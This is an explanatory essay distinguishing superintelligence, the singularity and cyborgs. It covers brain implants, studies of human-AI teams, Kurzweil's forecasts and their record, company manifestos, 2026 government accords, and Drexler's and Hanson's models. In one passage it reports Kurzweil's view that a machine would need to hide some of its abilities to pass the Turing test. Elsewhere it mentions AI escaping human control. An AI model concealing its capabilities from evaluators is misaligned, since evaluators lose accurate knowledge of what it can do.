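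Nick's cursor is the nearest thing to an enhancement, but 8 to 10 bits per second is an average for able-bodied people, so some of them must be faster. Even a cursor ten times faster than any mouse would not make its user better at deciding where to click. The extra speed could be a real advantage in a game that rewards quick reactions, but it would save only a little time in mathematics or medicine.

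Neuralink's latest prototype gives its user more power by letting him delegate tasks to an AI model. During a 72-hour session at the home of a man with ALS, the company's engineers connected his speech implant to Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI. When he thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, Grok takes over the computer and carries it out. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink presents this as a first illustration of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow. It could equally illustrate why a faster link matters less than it used to, since the more an AI agent can do from a short instruction, the less information the user has to send. Anyone who can speak or type can also give the same instruction without an implant.

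### What became of mixed chess teams

Experiments with ordinary computers can test whether people and machines think better together. Vinge had wished for mixed chess teams, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The assisted match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, so the assistance helped the weaker player more.

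In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who had machines of their own. The amateurs were skilled at choosing which program to trust in which position. For some years, this was the standard example of a person and a machine together beating either one alone.

Mixed teams of people and chess programs seem to have had a real advantage over programs alone for ten to twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The advantage faded gradually as programs improved and people who overruled them were more and more often wrong. Correspondence chess still allows players to use programs, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

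Chess is an unusually hard test for the human partner because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so the human has no goal to supply. An architect's client can tell even the best design program what sort of house she wants, which it wouldn't otherwise know. Her knowledge would be useful even if she understood nothing about architecture.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone gathered results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This loss was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant.

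How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who were better at the task than the AI were apparently also better at judging when to rely on it. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

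The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of them tested much weaker systems than those of 2026. The pattern still casts doubt on the claim that people joined to machines can keep pace, because as AI systems improve, more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews rather than the birds.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop ideas for new products. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. This is good evidence that AI can amplify people's abilities in realistic work, but the experiment didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed.

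In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues compared language models working alone with people using the same models. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted them named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose.

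Participants often left out details that the models needed, or missed the right answer among several suggestions. These communication failures seem to help Musk's case, but they happened because participants didn't know which details mattered, and typing faster wouldn't have fixed that. A model that asked better questions might have solved the problem without surgery. The models in the study were from 2024, and later ones may already ask better questions.

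### Becoming superintelligent and keeping up

These results don't show that the enhancement claim is false. Nothing in principle prevents someone from replacing parts of a brain with better parts, and a person and an AI system together can already do many things that the person couldn't do alone. But the implants of 2026 transmit decisions from the brain without improving them, so faster cursor control is little reason to expect users to become more intelligent.

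If a person and a machine together became superintelligent, it would still be unclear whether the person had. One test, drawn from chess, is to remove the person and see whether the machine does worse. In 2005 chess programs did worse without their human partners, so it was fair to credit the team. If the machine does just as well alone, the person is part of a superintelligent system but hasn't become superintelligent. Bostrom's whole brain prosthesis would also fail this test, unless the original brain was still contributing something.

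The claim that people joined to machines could keep pace with superintelligence is harder to defend, at least in its strong version. The machine half of a partnership can get faster every year, while the biological half stays as it is. For a machine that thought a million times faster than a person, waiting one second for a human decision would be like a person waiting more than eleven and a half days. The machine would either have to wait, and fall behind machines with no human partner, or act without the person's decisions. Replacing the slow parts of the brain would avoid this choice, but only by turning the person into something closer to an upload.

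The weaker version, in which people only have to direct and check the machine, has better prospects, though it doesn't depend much on implants. At 10 bits per second, a person can still state a goal, reject a plan or order a halt, since each takes only a few words. Checking is harder, because the hotel-review experiment suggests that people are poor at judging a system that is better than they are. To keep up in this sense, people will need machines that explain their work in ways a slow reader can verify, and reasons to believe the explanations are honest.

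## Why are the three ideas so often confused?

Ray Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge, and his forecast combines superintelligence, cyborgs and the singularity. His books have reached far more readers than the papers of Good or Clynes and Kline, which is probably one reason people so often use one of the three words when they mean another.

### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. A judge in this test exchanges text messages with a machine and with people, and tries to tell which is the machine. Machines at this level would combine human pattern recognition with perfect memory and the ability to copy skills from one another. They would then redesign themselves repeatedly, too fast for unaided people to follow. Meanwhile, billions of nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell,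 would enter the brain's capillaries and communicate with neurons. By 2045, the machine part of human intelligence would do nearly all of the thinking.

Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps this order and both of the main dates.

| Step | 2005 book | 2024 book | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the Turing test | By the end of the 2020s | By 2029 | Human-level AI |
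| AI improves itself | Once machines can redesign themselves | During the 2030s | Superintelligence |
| Machines extend the brain | Nanobots in the capillaries | A link from the neocortex to the cloud, in the 2030s | Cyborgs |
| Merged intelligence dwarfs today's | 2045 | About 2045 | The singularity |

The neocortex is the folded outer part of the brain, which handles language and abstract thought.

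Superintelligence comes long before the singularity on this timetable. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil says a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test, because a judge would notice if it could solve any mathematical problem instantly. He thinks that by the time a machine can pass, AI would be far beyond the best humans in most fields, which comes close to the definition of superintelligence. He also writes that his readers are probably closer in time to the first superhuman AI than to the publication of his previous book in 2012. For someone reading in 2024, that means before about 2036.

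So people might live alongside superintelligent machines for a decade or more before the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* outlines Kurzweil's argument for this delay. The events of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough, and machines would not reach his billionfold threshold until the mid-2040s.

The cyborg step depends on the machines in the brain improving faster than the brain itself. The brain's capacity is more or less fixed, while Kurzweil expects the power of the machines inside it to double at least once a year. At one doubling a year, an implant that starts with a thousandth of the brain's capacity would match the brain after ten years and have a thousand times its capacity after twenty. But this assumes that the implant's extra capacity does the same sort of work as the brain, whereas doubling the processing power of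 a cochlear implant, for example, doesn't make its wearer think any better.

Kurzweil also uses "human" so broadly that machines could hardly overtake humanity. He writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will come out of a civilisation that already combines people and machines. By this standard, even a data centre with no living person attached to it would count as human. This definition would offer little reassurance to someone who wanted to remain entirely biological. Kurzweil expects the machines to look after such people using a trivial part of the machines' intellectual power. In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, a woman from 2004 called Molly worries that she will end up as a pet.

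The same chapter of the 2005 book contains all three theses that Yudkowsky later separated. Kurzweil calls the singularity the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, which is the accelerating-change thesis. The self-improvement cycle he describes is the intelligence-explosion thesis. He also writes that looking past the event horizon is difficult, although not impossible, which is a mild form of the event-horizon thesis. A reader could therefore accurately quote the book in support of any of the three.

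### What changed between the two books

In 2005, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period of change so fast and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life. He also called it the culmination of the merger between people and their technology, but his definition didn't mention merging. By 2024, he defined it as the event in which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power of their brains. If machines transformed the world by 2045 and nobody had merged with them, that would be a singularity under the 2005 definition but not under the 2024 one.

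In Kurzweil's 2005 version, nanobots inside the brain extend people's intelligence. By 2024, he has moved much of the added thinking to "virtual neurons in the cloud", though he still expects nanotechnology to provide the connection.

Kurzweil also lowered his estimate of how fast computing improves. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. In 2024 he wrote that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every sixteen months, and had grown about 11,200-fold since the first book came out. Yearly doubling over those roughly eighteen years would have produced about a 262,000-fold increase. He nevertheless concluded that "we have kept on schedule". If his date depended only on what a dollar buys, forty doublings from 2005 would now take until the late 2050s. But the threshold that AI Impacts describes is based on all the computing capacity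 produced in a year, so higher spending on chips could make up some of the difference.

It is less clear whether he has lowered his estimate of the result. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said the intelligence of the whole human-machine civilisation would have multiplied a billionfold by 2045. The 2024 book predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by the same year. The figures could both be right, since the first is for a civilisation and the second is for individual minds.

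Ray Kurzweil has given further definitions of the singularity in interviews. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said it is where computers "change who we are". In 2024 he told Science Friday that it basically means being able to shift our awareness between our own brains and the cloud. A listener who heard only the second definition would reasonably conclude that a singularity is something that happens to cyborgs.

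Journalists and reviewers have mostly taken up this version. Soon after the first book appeared, the Los Angeles Times ran an article titled *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. In 2024, TIME described the singularity as a moment when people merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces. A reviewer for the Cato Institute called the word a metaphor for that merger.

But Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, cites Kurzweil for nearly the opposite picture, in which the singularity is the sharp turn after machines become superintelligent, when AI development escapes human control. This version leaves people behind instead of including them in whatever pulls ahead, as Kurzweil does.

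Müller's survey suggests that the three ideas are also confused because the same people tend to discuss all of them. Writers who stress the benefits of superintelligence and those who stress its dangers are mostly enthusiastic about technology, and both groups are sympathetic to human enhancement and to survival in a different physical form. Someone who reads their books to learn about dangerous machines will also read about uploads and implants.

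### Dated predictions

Forecasters have predicted dates for different events, so their predictions differ in more than timing. The table shows where these predictions stood in December 2026.

| Forecast | Date | What it is about | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Superintelligence | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Superintelligence | Disputed, since nobody has yet used such means |
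| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence itself | 2005 to 2030 | Superintelligence, and with it the singularity | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: the singularity | 2021 | The singularity | Withdrawn |
| Kurzweil, 2005: a detailed understanding of every region of the brain | About 2025 | Brain science, as a route to AI | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999, 2005 and 2024: AI passes a valid Turing test | By 2029 | Human-level AI | Open |
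| Kurzweil, 2024: brains linked to the cloud | 2030s | Cyborgs | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024: people merged with far greater machine intelligence | 2045 | The singularity | Open |

Vinge hedged, as Good had, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky predicted 2021 in an early essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, but later marked the essay as obsolete, so it would be unfair to say he still held that forecast when the year came.

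Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level machine intelligence looks much less bold than it once did. He mentions a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected it around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, agreed with his date, and later moved as early as 2026. He joked that he now counted as someone who expects slow progress. In the Science Friday interview, he kept to 2029 but said human-level AI would probably arrive sooner.

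Whether a machine has already passed the Turing test depends on the rules. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. Kurzweil's bet on his forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has far stricter rules. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine must fool at least two of the judges.

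In 2005 Kurzweil expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and he thought they would come from scanning the brain and working out its principles. Language models came instead from training on enormous amounts of text. If he wins his bet, he will have been right about the date but mostly wrong about the method. The missed forecast about the brain also weakens the case for his later steps, because linking a brain to a computer requires an understanding of the brain that researchers don't yet have.

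### How accurate have his earlier predictions been?

Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports Kurzweil's claim that 86% of his 147 predictions proved accurate. The figure comes from his 2010 assessment of the predictions he had made for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (they came true a year or two late), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

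For an independent assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. About 42% of the grades were true or weakly true. One failed forecast was that people would produce most text by speaking to a computer. In 2009, nearly everyone still typed.

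In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. The volunteers rated about a quarter of them true or weakly true and just over half plainly false.

| Scorer | Predictions for | Items | True or nearly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | About 42% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | About 24% |

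The volunteers had to interpret vague statements, and a different group might have been more generous. But forecasters usually benefit from reading their own vague statements generously, so the volunteers' figures deserve more weight than Kurzweil's. Getting about two in five right ten years ahead is still respectable, because many of the statements were specific and would have seemed unlikely in 1999. The drop in accuracy between the ten-year and twenty-year forecasts is more worrying for his singularity forecast, which he made in 2005 for forty years ahead.

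Many of the failed predictions were of things that came late or are still coming, which suggests a consistent error about speed. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years, by 2053, drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would be available in five to ten years. More than twenty years later, the successful weight-loss drugs, such as semaglutide, work mainly by reducing appetite.

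*Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, Nautilus' review of his 2024 book, criticises Kurzweil for treating progress as a straight line when its history is full of diversions and dead ends. His computing charts hold up fairly well against this objection, because new kinds of hardware kept replacing old ones. The objection is a bigger problem for his forecasts about medicine and the brain, where a faster computer may not help with the slowest step.

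### How companies use the words

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* uses the terms "singularity" and "superintelligence" without defining either. It opens with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman says that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence and that scientists who use AI to speed up AI research are already part of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He also describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, on which the singularity happens bit by bit and "the merge" happens slowly. He expects some people to "plug in".

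Altman's essay therefore contains Kurzweil's whole story, including the cyborgs, in far fewer words. It also contains the conflicts between Yudkowsky's three schools. If people had passed an event horizon, they should be unable to see what comes next, but Altman predicts useful robots for 2027 and a great abundance of intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He expects people in that decade to still love their families and swim in lakes. A future with that much continuity would hardly be a singularity in von Neumann's sense. Altman and Musk's claim in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived might have been right in the loosest sense of the word, but it was far from established in the others.

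Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) doesn't define superintelligence. He writes that Meta has begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence is "now in sight". He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence that helps them pursue their goals, make things and be better friends. He expects people's main computing devices to be glasses that can see what they see and hear what they hear.

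Taken literally, this would mean giving billions of people an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly all fields. Helping someone be a better friend would take much less, and much of what Zuckerberg describes is intelligence amplification with a very good assistant. Someone wearing the glasses would have no artificial parts, but Clark might call her a cyborg if she relied on the glasses enough. Meta sells smart glasses, so the future the essay describes suits the company's products.

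Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI work, narrowed the term "superintelligence" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025). He wants systems that stay within limits and tend to concentrate on particular domains, such as medical diagnosis. A machine that outdid every doctor at diagnosis and could do nothing else would be extremely valuable, but like a chess program, it would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

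### How campaigners and governments use them

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is much more precise. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Good's and Bostrom's definitions. The phrase "all humans" is ambiguous, since a machine could outperform every individual mathematician and still achieve less than all mathematicians together.

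The statement claims that leading companies want to build superintelligence within about a decade and that doing so could cause great harm, possibly including human extinction. Neither claim requires a singularity or mentions implants. Someone who expected AI to improve slowly and steadily for ten years, or who thought Kurzweil's merger was nonsense, could still sign it.

Governments began to use the term prominently in September 2026. On the 29th, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its exact definition of superintelligence matters little in practice, because these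 duties would work the same way if a company's best system were merely good at programming. The definition would matter much more for the prohibition that the 2025 statement demands, because regulators would have to decide which projects it covered.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it, but the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. In early October, Trump also named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". In these titles, the term is mostly a name for advanced AI and the rivalry over it, not a claim that any machine has reached a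 particular level.

### Is it a religious story, or an advertisement?

Critics have long compared the singularity to the end of the world in religious prophecy. The columnist Alex Beam likened it to the Christian Rapture, in which believers rise to heaven, and the philosopher John Gray compared it to apocalyptic myths in which a single event interrupts history. Müller finds clear religious undertones in talk of all-knowing beings, a last day and immortality beyond our present bodies. He also raises the well-known problem in the theory of knowledge of whether people can know the ways of an omniscient mind.

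Kurzweil's writing makes it easy to compare the singularity to a religion. He describes his discovery of it as "a progressive awakening" and calls it a destiny. He uses "singularitarian" for a person who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. He calls the last of his six epochs of evolution "The Universe Wakes Up", and in it intelligence spreads from Earth and fills matter with computation. He says that his family raised him in a religion of "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". Fisher and Severini report that he answered "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary about him asked whether God exists.

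According to Fisher and Severini, some writers who expected AI to transform the world found Kurzweil's mysticism embarrassing and stopped using the movement's language, though it isn't clear that they gave up its assumptions. If this account is right, it explains some of the confusion. A forecast that people would once have called the singularity is now often called superintelligence, even when its main claim is about the speed of change.

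Others suspect a commercial motive. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that public discussion often treats human-level AI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while engineers at AI companies pursue it as a serious goal. Claiming that superintelligence is close helps a company raise money and recruit. Warning about its dangers can also benefit a company. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some chief executives who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect them from new competitors. Critics can find a selfish motive for both optimism and pessimism, so motives alone are a poor guide to which view is correct.

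The reply to both criticisms is that a story's appeal doesn't settle whether its claims are true. People told stories about flying, such as the myth of Icarus, for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and those stories were never evidence that aeroplanes wouldn't work. Chip prices, the returns to research and the results of implant trials don't depend on how inspiring people find the story.

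A strong wish for an outcome is still a reason to check a forecast carefully. Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045, and according to TIME he takes 80 pills a day to improve his chances of living until technology can keep him alive indefinitely. He may therefore have had a motive to choose a date he might live to see. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no clear tendency among AI forecasters in general to place the event within their own lifetimes. They did find that many forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, which suggests habit more than evidence. Kurzweil, by contrast, has not pushed his dates back as they have approached.

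Müller also replies that the risk deserves discussion even if a singularity is very unlikely, because so much would be at stake and the sceptics could be wrong. Suppose the chance of a disaster that killed everyone was one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be eight million lives. This is a good argument for having some people work on the problem, but only if evidence about AI gives us reason to put the chance at one in a thousand rather than one in a trillion. Without such evidence, the same arithmetic would justify attention to any story with high enough stakes. Müller reports the opposing view that ethics should concentrate on the smaller problems that actual AI systems already cause.

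### Can believing in a singularity change events?

People act on the belief that a singularity is coming, whether or not it is. In the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Its "social singularity" is a break in the way society works, caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is approaching. The response would have to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation wouldn't be enough. Jedlička's main point is that society could react before the technology arrives, whereas most accounts assume it reacts afterward.

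The paper is a reply to scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI and put up little resistance. Jedlička thinks such passivity is unlikely because people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines two decades later. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost work or independence to it. The fight might stop the technology before it reached any threshold, or the companies might win and carry on.

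Belief can also speed up the technology. Fisher and Severini argue that confidence in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. Suppose two companies would each prefer to spend five years on safety testing, but each believes the other is two years from superintelligence. Both will be tempted to cut the testing short, even if both are wrong about their rival. Vinge included this kind of competition in his 1993 argument that the singularity was inevitable.

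The comparison with a bank run has a limit. A bank can fail simply because its customers expect it to, but expecting a superintelligence can't create one if the methods don't work. Investors who believe it is coming do pay for chips, researchers and electricity. If the returns to research are high, that money could bring superintelligence years sooner, and if they are low, it might produce only an expensive burst of progress.

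It is also hard to tell when a social singularity has happened. Jedlička doesn't say how large a response must be and admits that the framework isn't a complete predictive model. Governments are already negotiating about superintelligence before one exists, which is the kind of anticipation the paper describes, but a voluntary accord may not redirect much. Local campaigns have stopped American data centres, but residents who worry about noise or electricity bills may have no opinion about the singularity.

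A strong enough response would make the forecasts that name a date harder to judge. If the campaign for a prohibition succeeded and 2045 passed without a superintelligence, Kurzweil's prediction would have failed, but that would not show that the technology was impossible. His forecast might have helped to prevent its development.

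## Can one come about without the others?

A singularity could happen without a superintelligence if a campaign against AI changed society so much that people called the change a singularity. Writers have also described most of the other possible combinations.

The table compares the ideas, with Yudkowsky's three theses about the singularity on separate rows. Nobody can refute a definition, so the last column gives an observation that would count against the forecast usually made with each idea.

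| Idea | Kind of thing | Threshold | Speed | Place of humans | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A level of ability | Far beyond the best humans in nearly all fields | Any | Open: people might control it, obey it or become it | AI stays near the level of the best humans for decades despite heavy investment |
| Singularity: accelerating change | A pattern in history | None, so the forecaster has to choose one | Faster and faster, along a smooth curve | People may drive the change or merge with it | Doubling times get longer for many years |
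| Singularity: event horizon | A limit on prediction | The first minds greater than ours | Any | People can't foresee what follows | Detailed forecasts keep coming true after such minds appear |
| Singularity: intelligence explosion | A feedback loop | Machines that improve machines well enough to keep the loop going | Usually fast, though Chalmers allows decades | People start the loop, which then no longer needs them | AI does nearly all AI research, and progress slows anyway |
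| Cyborg | A kind of body | One working artificial part | Any | A living body, usually human, is part of it | Nothing, since cyborgs exist; better implants that never improved anyone's thinking would count against enhancement |

An intelligence explosion by definition ends in superintelligence, so it can't happen without producing one. But people could also build a superintelligence slowly by themselves, without an explosion. The event-horizon thesis also requires minds greater than ours, though perhaps only slightly greater. A singularity could happen without superhuman minds only if the word is used more loosely, to mean very fast or very strange change.

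No future can strictly be without cyborgs, because people with implants already exist. "Without cyborgs" here means that they play no important part.

### Cyborgs alone, machines alone and all three

Casey Harrell's speech implant let him talk to his family again without making anyone superintelligent or speeding up technological change. In the 1998 discussion by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan imagined much more radical direct links between brains, which would merge people into a shared pool of thinking ability. He thought this would transform what it means to be human, but that an economist might notice only a modest rise in output. Companies already combine many minds to make things that no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. Neural links might lower training costs and make people more honest with each other, but he thought the process would be the same.

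In Vinge's "Metaman" scenario, people and machines would merge gradually, combining cyborgs and superintelligence with what he called a very gentle takeoff. When the subject came up at a 1982 conference, an audience member said that this version had happened centuries ago.

Good's ultraintelligent machine would bring superintelligence and a singularity without cyborgs. It improves by designing its successors, and no step in that process requires an implant.

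A person can also forecast superintelligence without accepting the usual arguments for a singularity. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of AI researchers instead. He concluded from the surveys that human-level machines were likely by mid-century and that superintelligence might follow soon after. But Fisher and Severini suspect that many of the researchers already believed in a singularity. If so, the survey answers partly reflected the arguments that Bostrom had rejected.

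Kurzweil expects all three, so his forecast is wrong if any one of them doesn't happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2045, a 50% chance that it would then transform life quickly, and, if both happened, a 20% chance that most people would also have merged with machines. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of all three.

### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people wrongly picture superintelligence as a single mind with goals because their theories began as idealised models of human decision-makers. AI developers mostly produce services, such as translation or image recognition. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

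A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. It would gain nothing from making plans about the future of the world. On its own, it would be what Bostrom called a domain-specific superintelligence, which *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes from full superintelligence.

In Drexler's proposal, full generality comes from the whole collection of services, which includes a service for developing new ones. Suppose a hospital wants help planning an operation that no existing system can plan. The development service would interpret the request, suggest ways to meet it, ask questions, build and test a system, and improve it based on its performance in use. If such a collection could soon do any task far better than people, it would be superintelligent without containing a single superintelligent agent. In his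 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" corresponds to "general" in AGI.

This separates superintelligence from a superintelligent agent, but not from a singularity. Drexler reasons that AI will gradually speed up all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. He calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. The improvement would happen across many laboratories and tools rather than inside one machine that keeps rewriting itself. Shah's (2019) summary of Drexler's work, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, likewise puts the explosion before any single general agent arrives.

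Drexler says his model assumes nothing about pace, so anyone who argues that superintelligence could come without a singularity must give a reason why it would arrive slowly or have slow effects. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually through a series of systems, each slightly smarter than the last. However, gradual progress isn't necessarily slow. AISafety.info cites another researcher, Paul Christiano, who predicts a "slow takeoff" but thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, with growth that eventually becomes hyperbolic.

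Slow adoption is a better reason to think superintelligence could come without a singularity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that regulation, liability, reorganisation and missing infrastructure will delay the use of AI however capable it is. If a superintelligent service designed a cancer drug in an afternoon, patients might still wait years for trials to finish. If most of its work faced similar delays, the arrival of superintelligence might feel no more sudden than the spread of electricity.

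People who expect rapid diffusion reply that highly capable systems could adapt themselves to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. They also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. That shows how quickly people will try a new program, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly a court or a hospital will reorganise around one.

The most serious objection to Drexler's model is that people will build general agents anyway. The owner of a small business might prefer one agent that can run the whole office over a collection of separate services. Drexler had argued that such agents offered no compelling value. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he conceded that language models had made general agents look easier to build than he had thought, and that their development seemed likely. He had also expected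 specialised services to come from specialised systems, but one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions.

Drexler replied that a system with general ability can still fill a focused role. Companies adapt general models to particular tasks, and he knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than a group of task-focused ones. He added that his report had always allowed for dangerous agents. His concession weakens the forecast that services will mostly replace agents, but a superintelligence could still consist of many limited systems.

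### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson describes a singularity that doesn't require anyone to be more intelligent than people are now. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and extremely rapid change. By this definition, the shifts to farming and to industry were both singularities.

| Era | Doubling time | Compared with the era before |
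|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast |
| Industry | About 15 years | 60 times as fast |
| The next era, if the pattern continues | About 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times as fast |

Hanson gives the next doubling time as a week to a month. The times in the table are longer because they come from dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60. A month is within both ranges. Two earlier transitions are very little evidence for a pattern, and Hanson admits that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue.

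Hanson has a separate argument about what would cause the change. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so the economy's main shortage is human time. Even spectacular progress in manufacturing would improve less than a tenth of the American economy, whereas a cheap substitute for skilled people would affect nearly all of it. He thought whole brain emulation was the most likely way to get such a substitute. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

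Hanson asks why these machines would make the economy double in months when machines have replaced workers for centuries without doing so. He answers by comparing tasks to a landscape, where the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage over machines are on the highest ground and the sea covers those that machines do better. When machines improve, the sea rises and some workers lose their jobs, but tasks on dry land can become more valuable. For example, mass-produced cars reduced the pay of saddle makers and raised that of car designers.

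So far, machines have taken over human work a little at a time. But a brain emulation would be about as good as a person at almost everything, so a small further fall in the cost of emulations would let them take over much of the remaining work. Firms could then copy a trained worker immediately instead of waiting decades for a child to grow up. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and the extra spending on computers would make them improve even faster. Hanson says the forecast doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent.

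The best objection is that this world would contain superintelligence after all. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to run at up to a thousand times human speed. He also expects most of them to be copies of at most about a thousand exceptionally productive people, each copied perhaps billions or trillions of times, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Bostrom would probably class such a population as both a speed and a collective superintelligence. Its engineers could also work for a thousand subjective years in every calendar year to build minds better than their own.

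Hanson can reply that his argument doesn't depend on any of this. Even emulations that thought at normal speed would end the shortage of skilled labour, and by Chalmers's definition, speed alone doesn't make a mind more intelligent. This is a good defence of the claim that superintelligence isn't needed to cause an economic singularity, but a weaker argument that the world would stay without a superintelligence for long.

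Physical industry also might not be able to double every month. Faster thinking wouldn't make concrete set faster, so construction would limit the growth of emulations unless they found much faster ways to mine, build and manufacture. In defense of rapid growth, a commenter on Econlib argued that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that planning would also happen a thousand times faster.

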